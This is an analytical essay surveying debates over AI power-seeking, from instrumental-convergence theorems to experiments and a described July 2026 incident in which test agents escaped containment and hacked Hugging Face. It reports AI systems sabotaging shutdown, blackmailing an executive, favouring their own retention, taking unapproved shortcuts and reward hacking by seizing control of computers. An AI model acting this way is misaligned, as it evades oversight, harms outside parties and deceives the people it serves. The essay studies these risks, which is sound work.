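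In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) now say outright that they expect AI to keep improving rapidly. They have founded a research organisation to study, among other things, whether AI can take over AI research. In their first tests, AI agents attempted open-ended research and wrote papers, which expert reviewers firmly rejected.

That is useful evidence against the strongest claims about automated research, but it comes from two case studies. AI companies also have stronger models than the public does, and agents that cannot write a good paper can still run experiments and make the companies' researchers much faster.

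Narayanan also says the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. He doubts that even this would transform the economy overnight, since new drugs would still need clinical trials that often last 10 to 15 years. This is a good answer about medicine and jobs, but it is less reassuring about control, because a system trying to escape supervision would not face that kind of delay.

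### Would ordinary controls be enough?

Narayanan and Kapoor respond to the paperclip maximiser with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. The robot breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, so its owner switches it off and has it redesigned. They argue that organisations give a system more responsibility only after it has behaved well with less, so a machine that followed instructions too literally to be safe would fail long before anyone put it in charge of a factory.

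This works against a machine that misbehaves early. But the machine in Bostrom's story behaves well until it could resist successfully, and models have become better at telling a test from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, because developers can examine a model's internals and use better AI to help detect deception. They don't want to rely on the model's good intentions in any case, and prefer controls such as giving each system only the access its task requires, monitoring it as it works, making its actions reversible, and installing automatic cut-outs like those that halt trading when a stock market plunges.

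They expect market forces to encourage such controls, and cite self-driving cars as an example. Waymo, which had a reputation for caution, did well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and then fell behind. They think markets fail when the harm from a company's carelessness can fall on others, and that regulation is then needed. The July incident is such a case, because the agents attacked somebody else's computers.

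### LeCun on dominance

Yann LeCun, who won the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, does not share their fears. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Evolution gave some social animals that drive because it helped them survive and reproduce. Machines did not evolve, so they will have it, they argued, only if somebody designs it into them.

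LeCun, who left Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, restated the conclusion in Seoul on 12 October 2026. According to a Korean news site's report (Park 2026, *Yann LeCun: "AI Ruling Humanity Is Science Fiction"*), he said that AI improves gradually in many fields, so no superpowered system can suddenly appear and rule humanity. He said today's AI reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions, since AI companies run on software. He also said that with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets. But jets are safe partly because regulators must certify them before they carry passengers, and AI companies generally need no such approval to start using a new system internally.

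If LeCun is right, investigators will trace harm done by AI to bad instructions or bad engineering, not to a lust for power. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he says this happened in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and the closed-off test environments meant to contain them were leaky. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible.

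That may well be right, and it would make the incident preventable. It doesn't contradict Omohundro, who didn't use "drives" to mean urges. An agent can break into a computer because doing so helps with its task, without wanting to dominate anybody. LeCun has a good argument against the resentful robots of films, but it doesn't address the paperclip maximiser, which doesn't want power for its own sake.

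### Who benefits from the warnings

James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, thinks the important question is who gains from talk of superintelligence. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (December 2025), he argues that AI executives who warn of godlike machines present themselves as the only people responsible enough to build them, and that the public then debates an imaginary future instead of the power those companies already have. His examples include Amazon warehouses, where handheld devices direct workers' movements and track their breaks, and the badly paid moderators who view images of child abuse to train AI filters.

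The failed attempt to dismiss Sam Altman as OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 supports O'Sullivan's point about who is in charge. The board had the formal authority to remove him. Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in the company, had no such authority, but it offered to hire Altman and any staff who followed him. Employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned.

O'Sullivan's suspicion of forecasts has held up less well. He wrote that experts had promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the last century, and that they kept pushing the date back. Within a year of his essay, AI agents were often finishing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more.

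The claim about distraction is partly testable. In survey experiments published in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi studied more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but did not reduce their concern about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. But the experiments measured readers' opinions, and O'Sullivan is mainly concerned with the priorities of governments and funders.

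If the warnings served the companies, they should have led to light regulation. This year they also led to the bill from Sanders and Casar, under which a company could be forced to dissolve. LeCun, who is critical of the warnings, calls them "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", nearly the opposite of O'Sullivan's view. Neither opinion establishes whether the warnings are true. Wiener and Good were worried decades before any of these companies existed.

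Other critics object to how talk of the danger affects the public. LeCun says in Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026) that some high-school students are depressed because they expect AI to cause human extinction. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a "science-fiction term" and that discussing it is harmless occasionally but very harmful when it dominates. Some people who distrust the industry also reject Narayanan and Kapoor's vocabulary, as the title of education writer Audrey Watters's November talk, *Refusing "Normal Technology"* (2026), shows.

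### Common ground with opponents of concentration

O'Sullivan wants some computing power to be publicly or cooperatively owned, and he wants citizens' assemblies to have real authority over uses such as facial recognition. He would also consider requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and setting international limits on the most dangerous research. Here his views are surprisingly close to those of the people whose fears he criticises.

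Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting powerful AI to a few holders because everyone would then depend on the same few models and be exposed to their flaws. They write that if one company's agent controlled nearly every consumer device, that concentration of power would be a bigger problem than the possibility of an accident. Narayanan reasons similarly about thought experiments in which AI systems own companies and hire and fire people. He considers that future catastrophic for democracy and human dignity even if the systems are perfectly aligned, and he would use law and politics to prevent it.

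Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Some measures, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and stronger defences for hospitals and power grids, would help whoever is right. Others, including open-weight releases and more competition, would reduce the concentration of power but could make a superintelligence harder to control if one arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing even these, but cautiously and with a readiness to change course. For open weights, changing course would affect only later models.

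## Would almost any goal lead a capable system to seek power?

The worry about power-seeking rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would share certain instrumental goals, including power. LeCun and Zador may well be right that machines have no urge to dominate, but the worry doesn't depend on one. Unusually for this debate, researchers can study the claim partly with mathematics. Several have proved theorems that support it, and several philosophers have asked how much those theorems establish.

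The standard version comes from *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012). Bostrom argues that several things would make an agent more likely to reach its final goal, across many different goals and circumstances, and infers that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He lists five: survival, unchanged final goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources. All but better technology resemble Omohundro's drives. Power isn't on the list, but later writers use it as a general heading because each of the five adds to what an agent can do.

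Bostrom attached exceptions to nearly every item on his list. An agent whose goals others can inspect might add keeping its word to its final goals so that they would trust it enough to make deals. An agent with good advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent may even stop needing intelligence it already has, as when a sea squirt larva fixes itself to a rock for life and then digests part of its brain. Agents that compete with others of similar power may not find extra resources worth the effort of acquiring them. Bostrom thought the case was strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals, and wrote that nobody yet fully understood how rivals would change it.

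### From useful to catastrophic

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects to the step from the first half of Bostrom's thesis to the second, and adds that even the second half is too weak to support fears of a catastrophe. He separates three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Goal Realization: power would help with a wide range of final goals.
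- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue it to such a degree that, if they succeeded, humanity would be permanently disempowered.

Hardly anyone disputes Goal Realization, but Thorstad argues that it doesn't imply the other claims. He has plenty of uses for money, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. People sometimes compromise these values, but few abandon them for a large gain, and most would find ruling the world rather unappealing. Likewise, an agent with many goals can find power useful without seeking it.

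The usual reply is that an AI system might lack those scruples, because developers cannot reliably train systems to have them. Thorstad accepts that some misalignment is likely, but thinks the argument needs a severe kind. A system that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or have some other goal that could grow large enough to outweigh that concern. The known cases of trained agents learning the wrong goal are much less severe. One agent, trained to open chests with keys, began to collect keys and ignore the chests, but it was a very simple system.

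Thorstad also tested the language model GPT-4o with an example from Russell. He asked it to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model can recognise the considerations a paperclip maximiser would ignore, but much weaker evidence about what a system does many steps into a task, when an obstacle is in its way and nobody is asking about ethics.

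### A region the agent doesn't care about

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) tried to state the informal argument mathematically. Their model divides the universe into regions, and at each step an agent chooses an action for every region. Some actions use up resources, and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the strategy that gives the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if nothing that happens there affects its score.

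Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that if an agent is indifferent to the region where people live, every optimal strategy takes resources from that region when two conditions hold. First, the taking must eventually yield more resources than it uses, as building solar panels does. Second, the gain must let the agent do better elsewhere than it could have done without it. They also prove that an agent that does care about the region still takes the resources if its gain elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's condition could add to or subtract from its score.

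A toy example called the Bit Universe shows how an agent's goal can lead it to take resources from others. Each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it values. It can burn a bit in any region, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Suppose a region it values reads 0000, and people live in another region that reads 0110. The agent burns all four of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn its own region into 1111. If it also valued 1s in the people's region, it would still burn or flip the 0s there, although the people might have wanted them left as they were.

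In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, an agent that could use the resources of both Earth and space would take both, unless stripping the Earth used up more resources than it yielded. A superintelligence would therefore not leave people alone just because space contains far more energy than the Earth. They estimate that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and that the plants and other living matter on an average square metre store roughly ten times that amount. The agent would trade with people only while trading brought in more than taking, so people would be safe while they were strong enough to make taking the worse option.

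The theorem about partial concern also makes Thorstad's bank example more precise. If a scruple is worth 10 to an agent, it prevents a theft that would bring in 9 but not one that would bring in 11. In the model, scruples can therefore protect people completely, but only if they outweigh everything the agent could gain by ignoring them, which may be a great deal if the agent is very capable.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe their theorems as mathematically easy and their model as simple. The agent always finds the best strategy, which no real system can do. It also exists outside the universe it acts on, so the model can represent its survival only awkwardly. Other agents are included only as part of the environment, with reactions the agent can predict. Most importantly, the model assumes a goal that entirely or almost entirely leaves people out, and it cannot be used to determine whether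 training would produce such a goal.

### Three chances in four

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) asked what can be predicted about an agent when almost nothing is known about its goal. A small example illustrates most of their idea. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final outcome, or continue, which lets it choose among three others. Because we don't know which outcome it prefers, we draw a reward for each of the four independently from the same distribution, say evenly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is then equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of the four require continuing, so continuing is best with probability 3/4.

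Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as, roughly, the best result the agent could get from there, averaged over the goals it might have. After shutdown the agent can get only one reward, which averages 0.5, but if it continues it can take the best of three, which averages 0.75. The best of n such rewards averages n/(n + 1), so power grows with the number of options, but each new option adds less.

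The theorems don't require rewards to be drawn at random. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 3, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in 6 of these and another outcome gets it in the other 18, so three quarters of the arrangements again favour continuing. Turner and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another. Under certain conditions, whatever the rewards are, at least as many rearrangements of them favour the action with more options as favour the other.

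They apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends on one final screen, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of different situations. Staying alive is therefore the better choice under most reward functions (rules that give each situation a reward), including many unrelated to the game's usual score. This holds even if the player has no fear of death, because dying leaves nothing further to choose.

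The argument also assumes that the agent acts optimally in an environment with a finite number of states, and always knows which state it is in. The agent must care about the long run, since one that looked only one step ahead would compare only the rewards for that step. The argument also counts every rearrangement equally, although some are much more likely than others to describe a goal that somebody would give a machine.

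Even when all of this holds, an agent may prefer the position with less power. In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can reach two destinations by a direct route, or take a detour that gives access to those two and a third. The detour offers more power (0.75 against 0.67), but for two thirds of reward functions the agent's favourite destination is one of the first two, so it does better to go there directly.

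### When the rewards are not symmetrical

The three chances in four depend on treating the four outcomes alike. Small changes in how the agent values them alter the answer a great deal:

| How the agent values the four outcomes | Chance that continuing is best |
|---|---|
| Four independent draws between 0 and 1 | 75% |
| One draw for shutdown, and one shared by all three other outcomes | 50% |
| Four independent draws, with 0.5 then added for shutdown | 27% |
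| Four independent draws, with 0.5 then subtracted for shutdown | 98% |

If the agent is indifferent between the three ways of continuing, having three is no better than having one. An analyst who counted every trivial variation as a separate outcome could push the figure as close to 100% as they liked. With 999 ways of continuing, all valued independently, it would be 99.9%.

The last two rows represent designers who make shutdown more or less attractive. The 0.5 could stand for training that rewards a system for accepting shutdown, or for a goal the system can't advance once it is off. Developers try to do the first, but customers pay for agents that finish their work, which may produce something like the second. The theorem about rearrangements remains true in all four cases, but we can no longer use it to predict what the agent will probably do, because the goals it counts are no longer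 equally likely.

Turner and colleagues state that their results do not prove that superintelligent systems will seek power. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking.

### Goals that survive training

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), by two of the same researchers, relaxes the assumption that agents act optimally. It shows that a similar tendency appears in many other ways of making decisions, provided that they are "retargetable", which roughly means that changing the goal can redirect the choice towards the larger set of options. This brings the mathematics closer to real systems, but a gap remains because developers train systems and keep one that behaves well, rather than choosing goals at random.

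Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, therefore count only the goals that fit an agent's training, which they call its training-compatible goal set. Their example is CoinRun, a game in which an agent learns to reach a coin. During training the coin is always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit everything the agent has done. When testers put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar assume that an agent has learned one goal from its training-compatible goal set at random.

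They then put the agent in a situation it never met in training, where it can shut down or continue. Shutting down gives its reward once, but the agent can visit some other states repeatedly. If it can stay in such a state, and values each later reward 10% less than the one before, the state is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 times its single reward. Shutting down can therefore be the better choice only if the agent's goal assigns it a higher reward than any such state.

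Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of those states produces a new goal. The high reward now belongs to a state that the agent can revisit, so the new goal favours continuing to run. Training cannot have ruled this goal out, because neither shutdown nor the other state appeared in training. If there are n such states, every goal that favours shutdown has n counterparts that don't, and at least n/(n + 1) of the goals favour continuing to run. With three states, that is again three in four.

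The proof depends heavily on a sharp break between training and the new situation. No state from training can be reachable from the new situation, and shutdown itself must be new to the agent. A developer who regularly shut the system down during training, and rewarded it for complying, would fix the value of shutdown, and the swap might then no longer fit the training record. This is encouraging, because the precaution takes little effort. It may not be fully effective, because a system that can tell a rehearsal from a real shutdown might treat the real one as new. Krakovna and Kramar list this sharp break among the assumptions they want others to relax, along with the random choice of goal and the idea that the agent learns a goal at all.

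Another argument is that training would leave systems with goals that are worse than random. According to *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), a system with a misaligned goal would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalise bad behaviour. Training would reward this good behaviour and so strengthen the misaligned goal behind it. If so, developers could be selecting for power-seeking without noticing. But this requires a system that already has a broad misaligned goal and understands its own training well enough to know when to behave well, so the argument explains how such a goal might survive better than how it would arise.

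### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad raises three objections to the theorem of Turner and colleagues, and thinks that much of what he says also applies to its successors. The simplest is that an agent might resist being switched off and then return to its task without trying to take over. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense, but they label this a conjecture. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a theorem about resources, but it assumes an agent that cares little or nothing about the people affected.

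His second objection is that the same counting argument implies there is an easy way to make nearly every dangerous agent harmless. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent might, for instance, count sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland has 97 states, the outside world has three, and the rewards are independent draws as before, entering Dreamland is best 97% of the time. One could reply that a clever agent would see that all 97 states amount to much the same thing, but this concedes that the number of states doesn't determine what the agent will do, and the same is true of ordinary shutdown.

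I think the second answer is clearly right, and that it weakens the theorem a good deal and Bostrom's informal argument less. A paperclip maximiser would stay out of Dreamland because there are no paperclips there, even if it could count many kinds of sheep. The informal argument relies on the goal being about something in the outside world that the agent can affect only while it is running. Many of the jobs people want AI agents to do have goals of this kind.

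Thorstad's last objection is that having good values needn't be a matter of luck, even if most rearrangements of those values would be bad. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If he swapped the values he puts on those two outcomes, he would be a robber, and if we add blackmail and murder to the list, most rearrangements of his values favour some crime. Yet he didn't narrowly escape being a criminal, because his upbringing never made those rearrangements likely. He argues that an intelligent system with a reasonable capacity for moral learning, trained on reasonably good data, could be just as unlikely to end up with the power-seeking values counted in the theorem. How well training does this in practice is an empirical question that we can't settle with the theorem or his example.

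### What follows from knowing nothing

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, initially grants Bostrom more, allowing that a superintelligence's desires might be random, and asks what that would let us predict. Like Thorstad, Gallow distinguishes between whether something would be useful to have and whether it is wise to pursue. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many projects, but Gallow isn't going to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. A superintelligence that only wanted to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be foolish to develop advanced technology first, because that would delay the milk.

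Gallow argues that we can't simply assume seeking power would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence than for people. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this would be an assumption about the superintelligence's desires, and if Bostrom is right, we can't infer an agent's final goals from its intelligence.

Gallow's central result concerns single decisions with no later choices. If desires are random, and no outcome is expected to satisfy them better than any other, then of any two acts each is equally likely to be the better one. Continuing is better than shutdown three times in four only because the agent can pick its favourite of the three remaining outcomes afterwards. If continuing led to one of those outcomes at random, the agent would compare the reward for shutdown with the average reward of the other three, and each would be higher half the time.

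Gallow finds that an agent with random desires will tend to favour acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its desires, and acts that give it more choices later. The first tendency arises because an uncertain act averages over many good and bad outcomes, so it is rarely the best of several acts. This tendency gives little support to the usual fears, because a new and disruptive agent might leave more to chance by surviving than by shutting down, and it might not know what choices it would make after improving its own intelligence.

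The second bias is in line with Bostrom's view, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a colleague, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals at all. The third bias is close to what Turner and colleagues proved, but Gallow warns against equating more choices with more power in the ordinary sense. As Thorstad notes, Gallow thinks that getting rid of people could even reduce an agent's options, by leaving it with fewer others to interact with. Gallow concludes that these biases "at best weakly support" the view that catastrophe is the default result of building a superintelligence.

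That conclusion is fair for random desires, but random desires are an odd model of AI because they are as likely to favour an empty universe as a busy one. People build agents to get things done. An agent that has to keep a factory running for ten years has a much stronger reason to stay switched on than one with random desires, though it may also have much stronger scruples. Learning more about a system's goals could therefore make power-seeking look either more or less likely than Gallow's model suggests.

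### Tarsney's grain of truth

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney looks for the part of the claim that survives these objections. He assumes that an agent maximises expected utility, which is the average value of an action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities. He also assumes that the agent values some outcomes more than others, but that its goals are unknown. Any such pattern of values is possible, and no outcome is more likely than another to be valuable to the agent. He defines power as the range of prospects an agent can bring about, where a prospect assigns a probability to each outcome.

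If one position offers every option that another offers and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra options widen the agent's range in every direction, any agent that isn't indifferent to everything will choose that position, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. Survival usually fits this pattern, because a destroyed agent can do nothing, while a surviving agent can usually get the same result by choosing to do nothing and has other options too. Free information also fits, because an agent can ignore what it learns.

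Gallow objects that some definitions make the claim that power is valuable true but uninteresting. A free ability to dance the Macarena also leaves an agent no worse off, yet we don't expect a superintelligence to dance it. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary. A more serious difficulty is that real choices rarely just add options. They open some and close others, which can make it unclear which position has more power.

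He proves that no definition can remove this difficulty completely. With four possible outcomes, his proof reduces to a choice between two kinds of power. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. The second lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each.

An easy-to-please agent that considers three outcomes perfect and one worthless will want to rule out the worthless one, because that gives it an expected value of 1, while making one of the perfect outcomes more likely gives it 5/6. A hard-to-please agent that considers one outcome perfect and three worthless will prefer to make the perfect one more likely, because that gives it an expected value of 1/2 instead of 1/3. Unless we know something about which kind of agent we are dealing with, we cannot use instrumental convergence to predict which power it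 is likely to seek.

### The exception for near-absolute power

An agent with absolute power would not face this difficulty. It could bring about any outcome with certainty, so it could rule out the worst and secure the best without having to choose between kinds of power. Whatever its goals, no other position could suit it better. Nobody will ever have absolute power in this strict sense, but Tarsney shows that nearly absolute power would be nearly as attractive.

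How tempting a bid for near-absolute power is depends on the agent's chance of success and on what it would give up, as with the machines that might disable their off switch. Suppose outcomes are scored by the agent's own standards, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and that a failed bid scores roughly 0 and a successful one roughly 1. An agent that can expect 0.95 without making the bid then needs a chance of success above 95% for it to be worthwhile, while one that can expect only 0.05 needs just over 5%.

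If a system were far more capable than everyone who might resist it, its chance of success could be so high that both agents would gain by trying. In a world of many comparably strong systems, companies and governments, the chance might be 2%, and neither would gain. Tarsney describes this second world as much like the present one. Even the most powerful people today cannot hope for anything like absolute power, and trying for it is dangerous and rules out a quiet private life. He thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use in predicting what agents will do in such a world.

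This gives people who oppose concentrated capability an argument that doesn't depend on who owns the system. A system could have good reason to cooperate while others can stop it and, with the same goals, good reason to take over once they can't. Bostrom made a similar point about rivals in 2012. The argument also suggests a second protection, which is to make sure a system can achieve most of what it values without seizing anything. That would help with the easily pleased agent at 0.95 but do little about one that wanted the whole universe.

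Tarsney leaves several gaps. An agent with a strong aversion to seeking power might refuse even a bid that was sure to succeed. If we knew nothing about its goals, an aversion would be no more likely than an attraction, but developers can try to train an aversion in. One agent can also gain power without another losing any. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody has lost any. Conflict arises when they want different toppings and stop giving way.

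He also does not defend the idea that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. But he says the exact probabilities matter less than they might seem to, because a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about". His argument does not require the agent to be a machine, so it applies equally to a company or government whose obedient AI could give it near-absolute power.

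## What AI systems have done when a task met an obstacle

No theorem can show which goals training gives a real system, so researchers run experiments. They put an AI model in a situation where breaking a rule would help it finish a task or keep running, and count how often it breaks the rule. The results range from never to nearly always. Much of this variation comes from how the researchers set up the situation, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing the experiment's design.

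### Stories about shutdown and replacement

In *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (2025), Yufei He and colleagues compared language models trained with direct rewards for successful results, including OpenAI's o1, with models trained with rewards for answers that people preferred. The researchers expected the first group to adopt more goals that nobody had asked for, because rewarding results can favour any strategy that works. In one case, a model told to make money tried to copy itself. In *Instrumental Choices* (2026), Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko object that tests like this often cover one type of behaviour or put the model under special pressure. Such examples are better evidence of what a model can do than of what it tends to do in ordinary work.

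In 2025, Palisade Research, an American non-profit, gave models simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. In some versions of the experiment, a model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism up to 97% of the time. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the models had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they told the models that the shutdown took priority, the models stopped resisting. Palisade still found some sabotage when models were explicitly instructed to allow the shutdown, but a result that depends so heavily on wording is poor evidence that the models have a settled wish to stay on.

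In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues gave 16 models from several companies control of email at a fictional firm. The emails revealed that an executive was about to replace the model and that he was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the model few gentler options, and the affair was obvious material for blackmail. A model trained on thousands of stories about threatened machines may have continued this scenario the way those stories usually go.

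Role-play doesn't explain everything. In a variant where Claude had to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real and 7% of those where it concluded it was being tested. Contrived tests could therefore make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (Chin, 2026) reviews experiments by Anthropic, Palisade and others, and attributes the behaviour to a system with tools and awareness of its situation pursuing a goal, rather than to a survival instinct.

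### Advice from an interested party

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 23 models whether a company should replace its AI system with a slightly better one. They used 1,000 cases, each with test scores for both systems, and gave each case to the model twice, first in the role of the old system and then in the role of the new one. An impartial judge would give the same advice in both roles. The researchers counted the cases in which a model advised keeping the old system when it played the old one, and switching when it played the new one.

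Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rate, 3.5%, and a version of Grok 4 the highest, 77.7%. A model answering at random would do this 25% of the time, but it would argue against its own side just as often, which Migliarini and colleagues found almost never happened. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better. Models invented costs of switching when they played the old system and dismissed the same costs when they played the new one.

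A lawyer who always argues for the current client would score 100% on this test without caring which system survived. The result is therefore only weak evidence that models try to preserve themselves, though it is a good reason not to let an AI system decide on its own replacement. More reasoning also reduced the bias. The version of the Chinese model Qwen3-30B that reasons before answering scored 33.2%, while the version that answers directly scored 76.6%.

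### When the permitted route is closed

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to make their tests undramatic as well as unambiguous. They gave ten models seven ordinary office tasks, such as keeping a cloud service within budget or submitting a computing job before a deadline. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, for instance taking credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The prompt never mentioned the shortcut, so the model had to discover it among the files and tools on its computer. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions, for a total of 1,680 runs.

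Models took the shortcut in 86 runs (5.1%). The table shows these runs by condition. Some of the counts are calculated from differences the researchers report.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official route open | 4 |
| The same, with monitoring | 6 |
| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes in existential terms | 3 |
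| Rule about the shortcut vague | 14 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official route blocked | 37 |

The overall figure includes 18 runs in which the rules allowed the shortcut. When the rules clearly forbade the shortcut and the official route was open, models took it in 17 of 840 runs, or 2%. When the official route was blocked, the rate rose to 17.6%. Telling a model that success was critical made no difference. In the two conditions that permitted the shortcut, models took it 17 times when it helped with the task and once when it didn't, which gives some support to instrumental convergence.

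In one blocked task, a cloud service was 500 credits short. The Chinese model GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and noted that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Two of Google's Gemini models produced 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 produced none in 168 runs each.

Finding no cases in 168 runs is reassuring, but it is statistically consistent with a true rate of nearly 2%. At that rate, a company that started 20,000 agents on similar tasks could see more than 300 cases. The tasks were also short and simplified, with no real people to harm. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs in only 11 runs that the model suspected a test, though a model may suspect one without writing it down. They saw no coherent planning against the user. In nearly nine in ten confirmed shortcuts, the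 model had tried the official route first.

A small follow-up with the Gemini models suggests two simple remedies. The models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs when the official route was blocked. Reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4, as did giving them an approved way to report that the task was stuck.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, tried to predict which models would misbehave in more serious situations. They scored 13 models on bad motives (including self-preservation and power-seeking), dangerous abilities and skill at evading monitors, and multiplied the three scores. They then ran 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only if the model completed a harmful objective without another AI model catching it. The combined score correlated with the models' failure rates at 0.84, which is high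 for so few models. But the researchers built the cases from the same factors as the score, so some agreement was to be expected.

Huang and colleagues also found that reasoning strengthened bad motives in newer Qwen models, though it had made older ones judge their own replacement more fairly. GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely in the simulations, but its chat version had a self-preservation rate of 61.3% in the replacement test. A model does not seem to have one general level of power-seeking that every test measures.

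### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into outside computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which nobody had directed them to attack. The main intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. OpenAI detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, connected it to Hugging Face on 20 July and disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

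According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal team had already seen agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission in late May. After a security alert on 27 June, staff found the same kind of activity and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

### Rewards for cheating and tasks without an answer

The way OpenAI trained the agents partly explains their behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. Sometimes the model earns that score in a way its developers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking. About ten years ago, an OpenAI program trained on a boat-racing game learned to score by hitting the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

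More capable models find more elaborate hacks. OpenAI's technical report describes a training task in which an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. The agent exploited a flaw in the test set-up, copied the original and received a high score. Another agent had to set the time on a social-media post, which the website didn't allow. It took control of the underlying computer, changed the time there and was also rewarded. When OpenAI reviewed the records, it found that this kind of probing had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident.

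Omohundro and Bostrom imagined an agent that works out from its goal that access and resources would be useful. More simply, a system can learn during training that getting more access tends to lead to reward, and it may then seek unrequested access in new tasks. OpenAI says only that the training may have contributed, and nobody outside the company has tested this.

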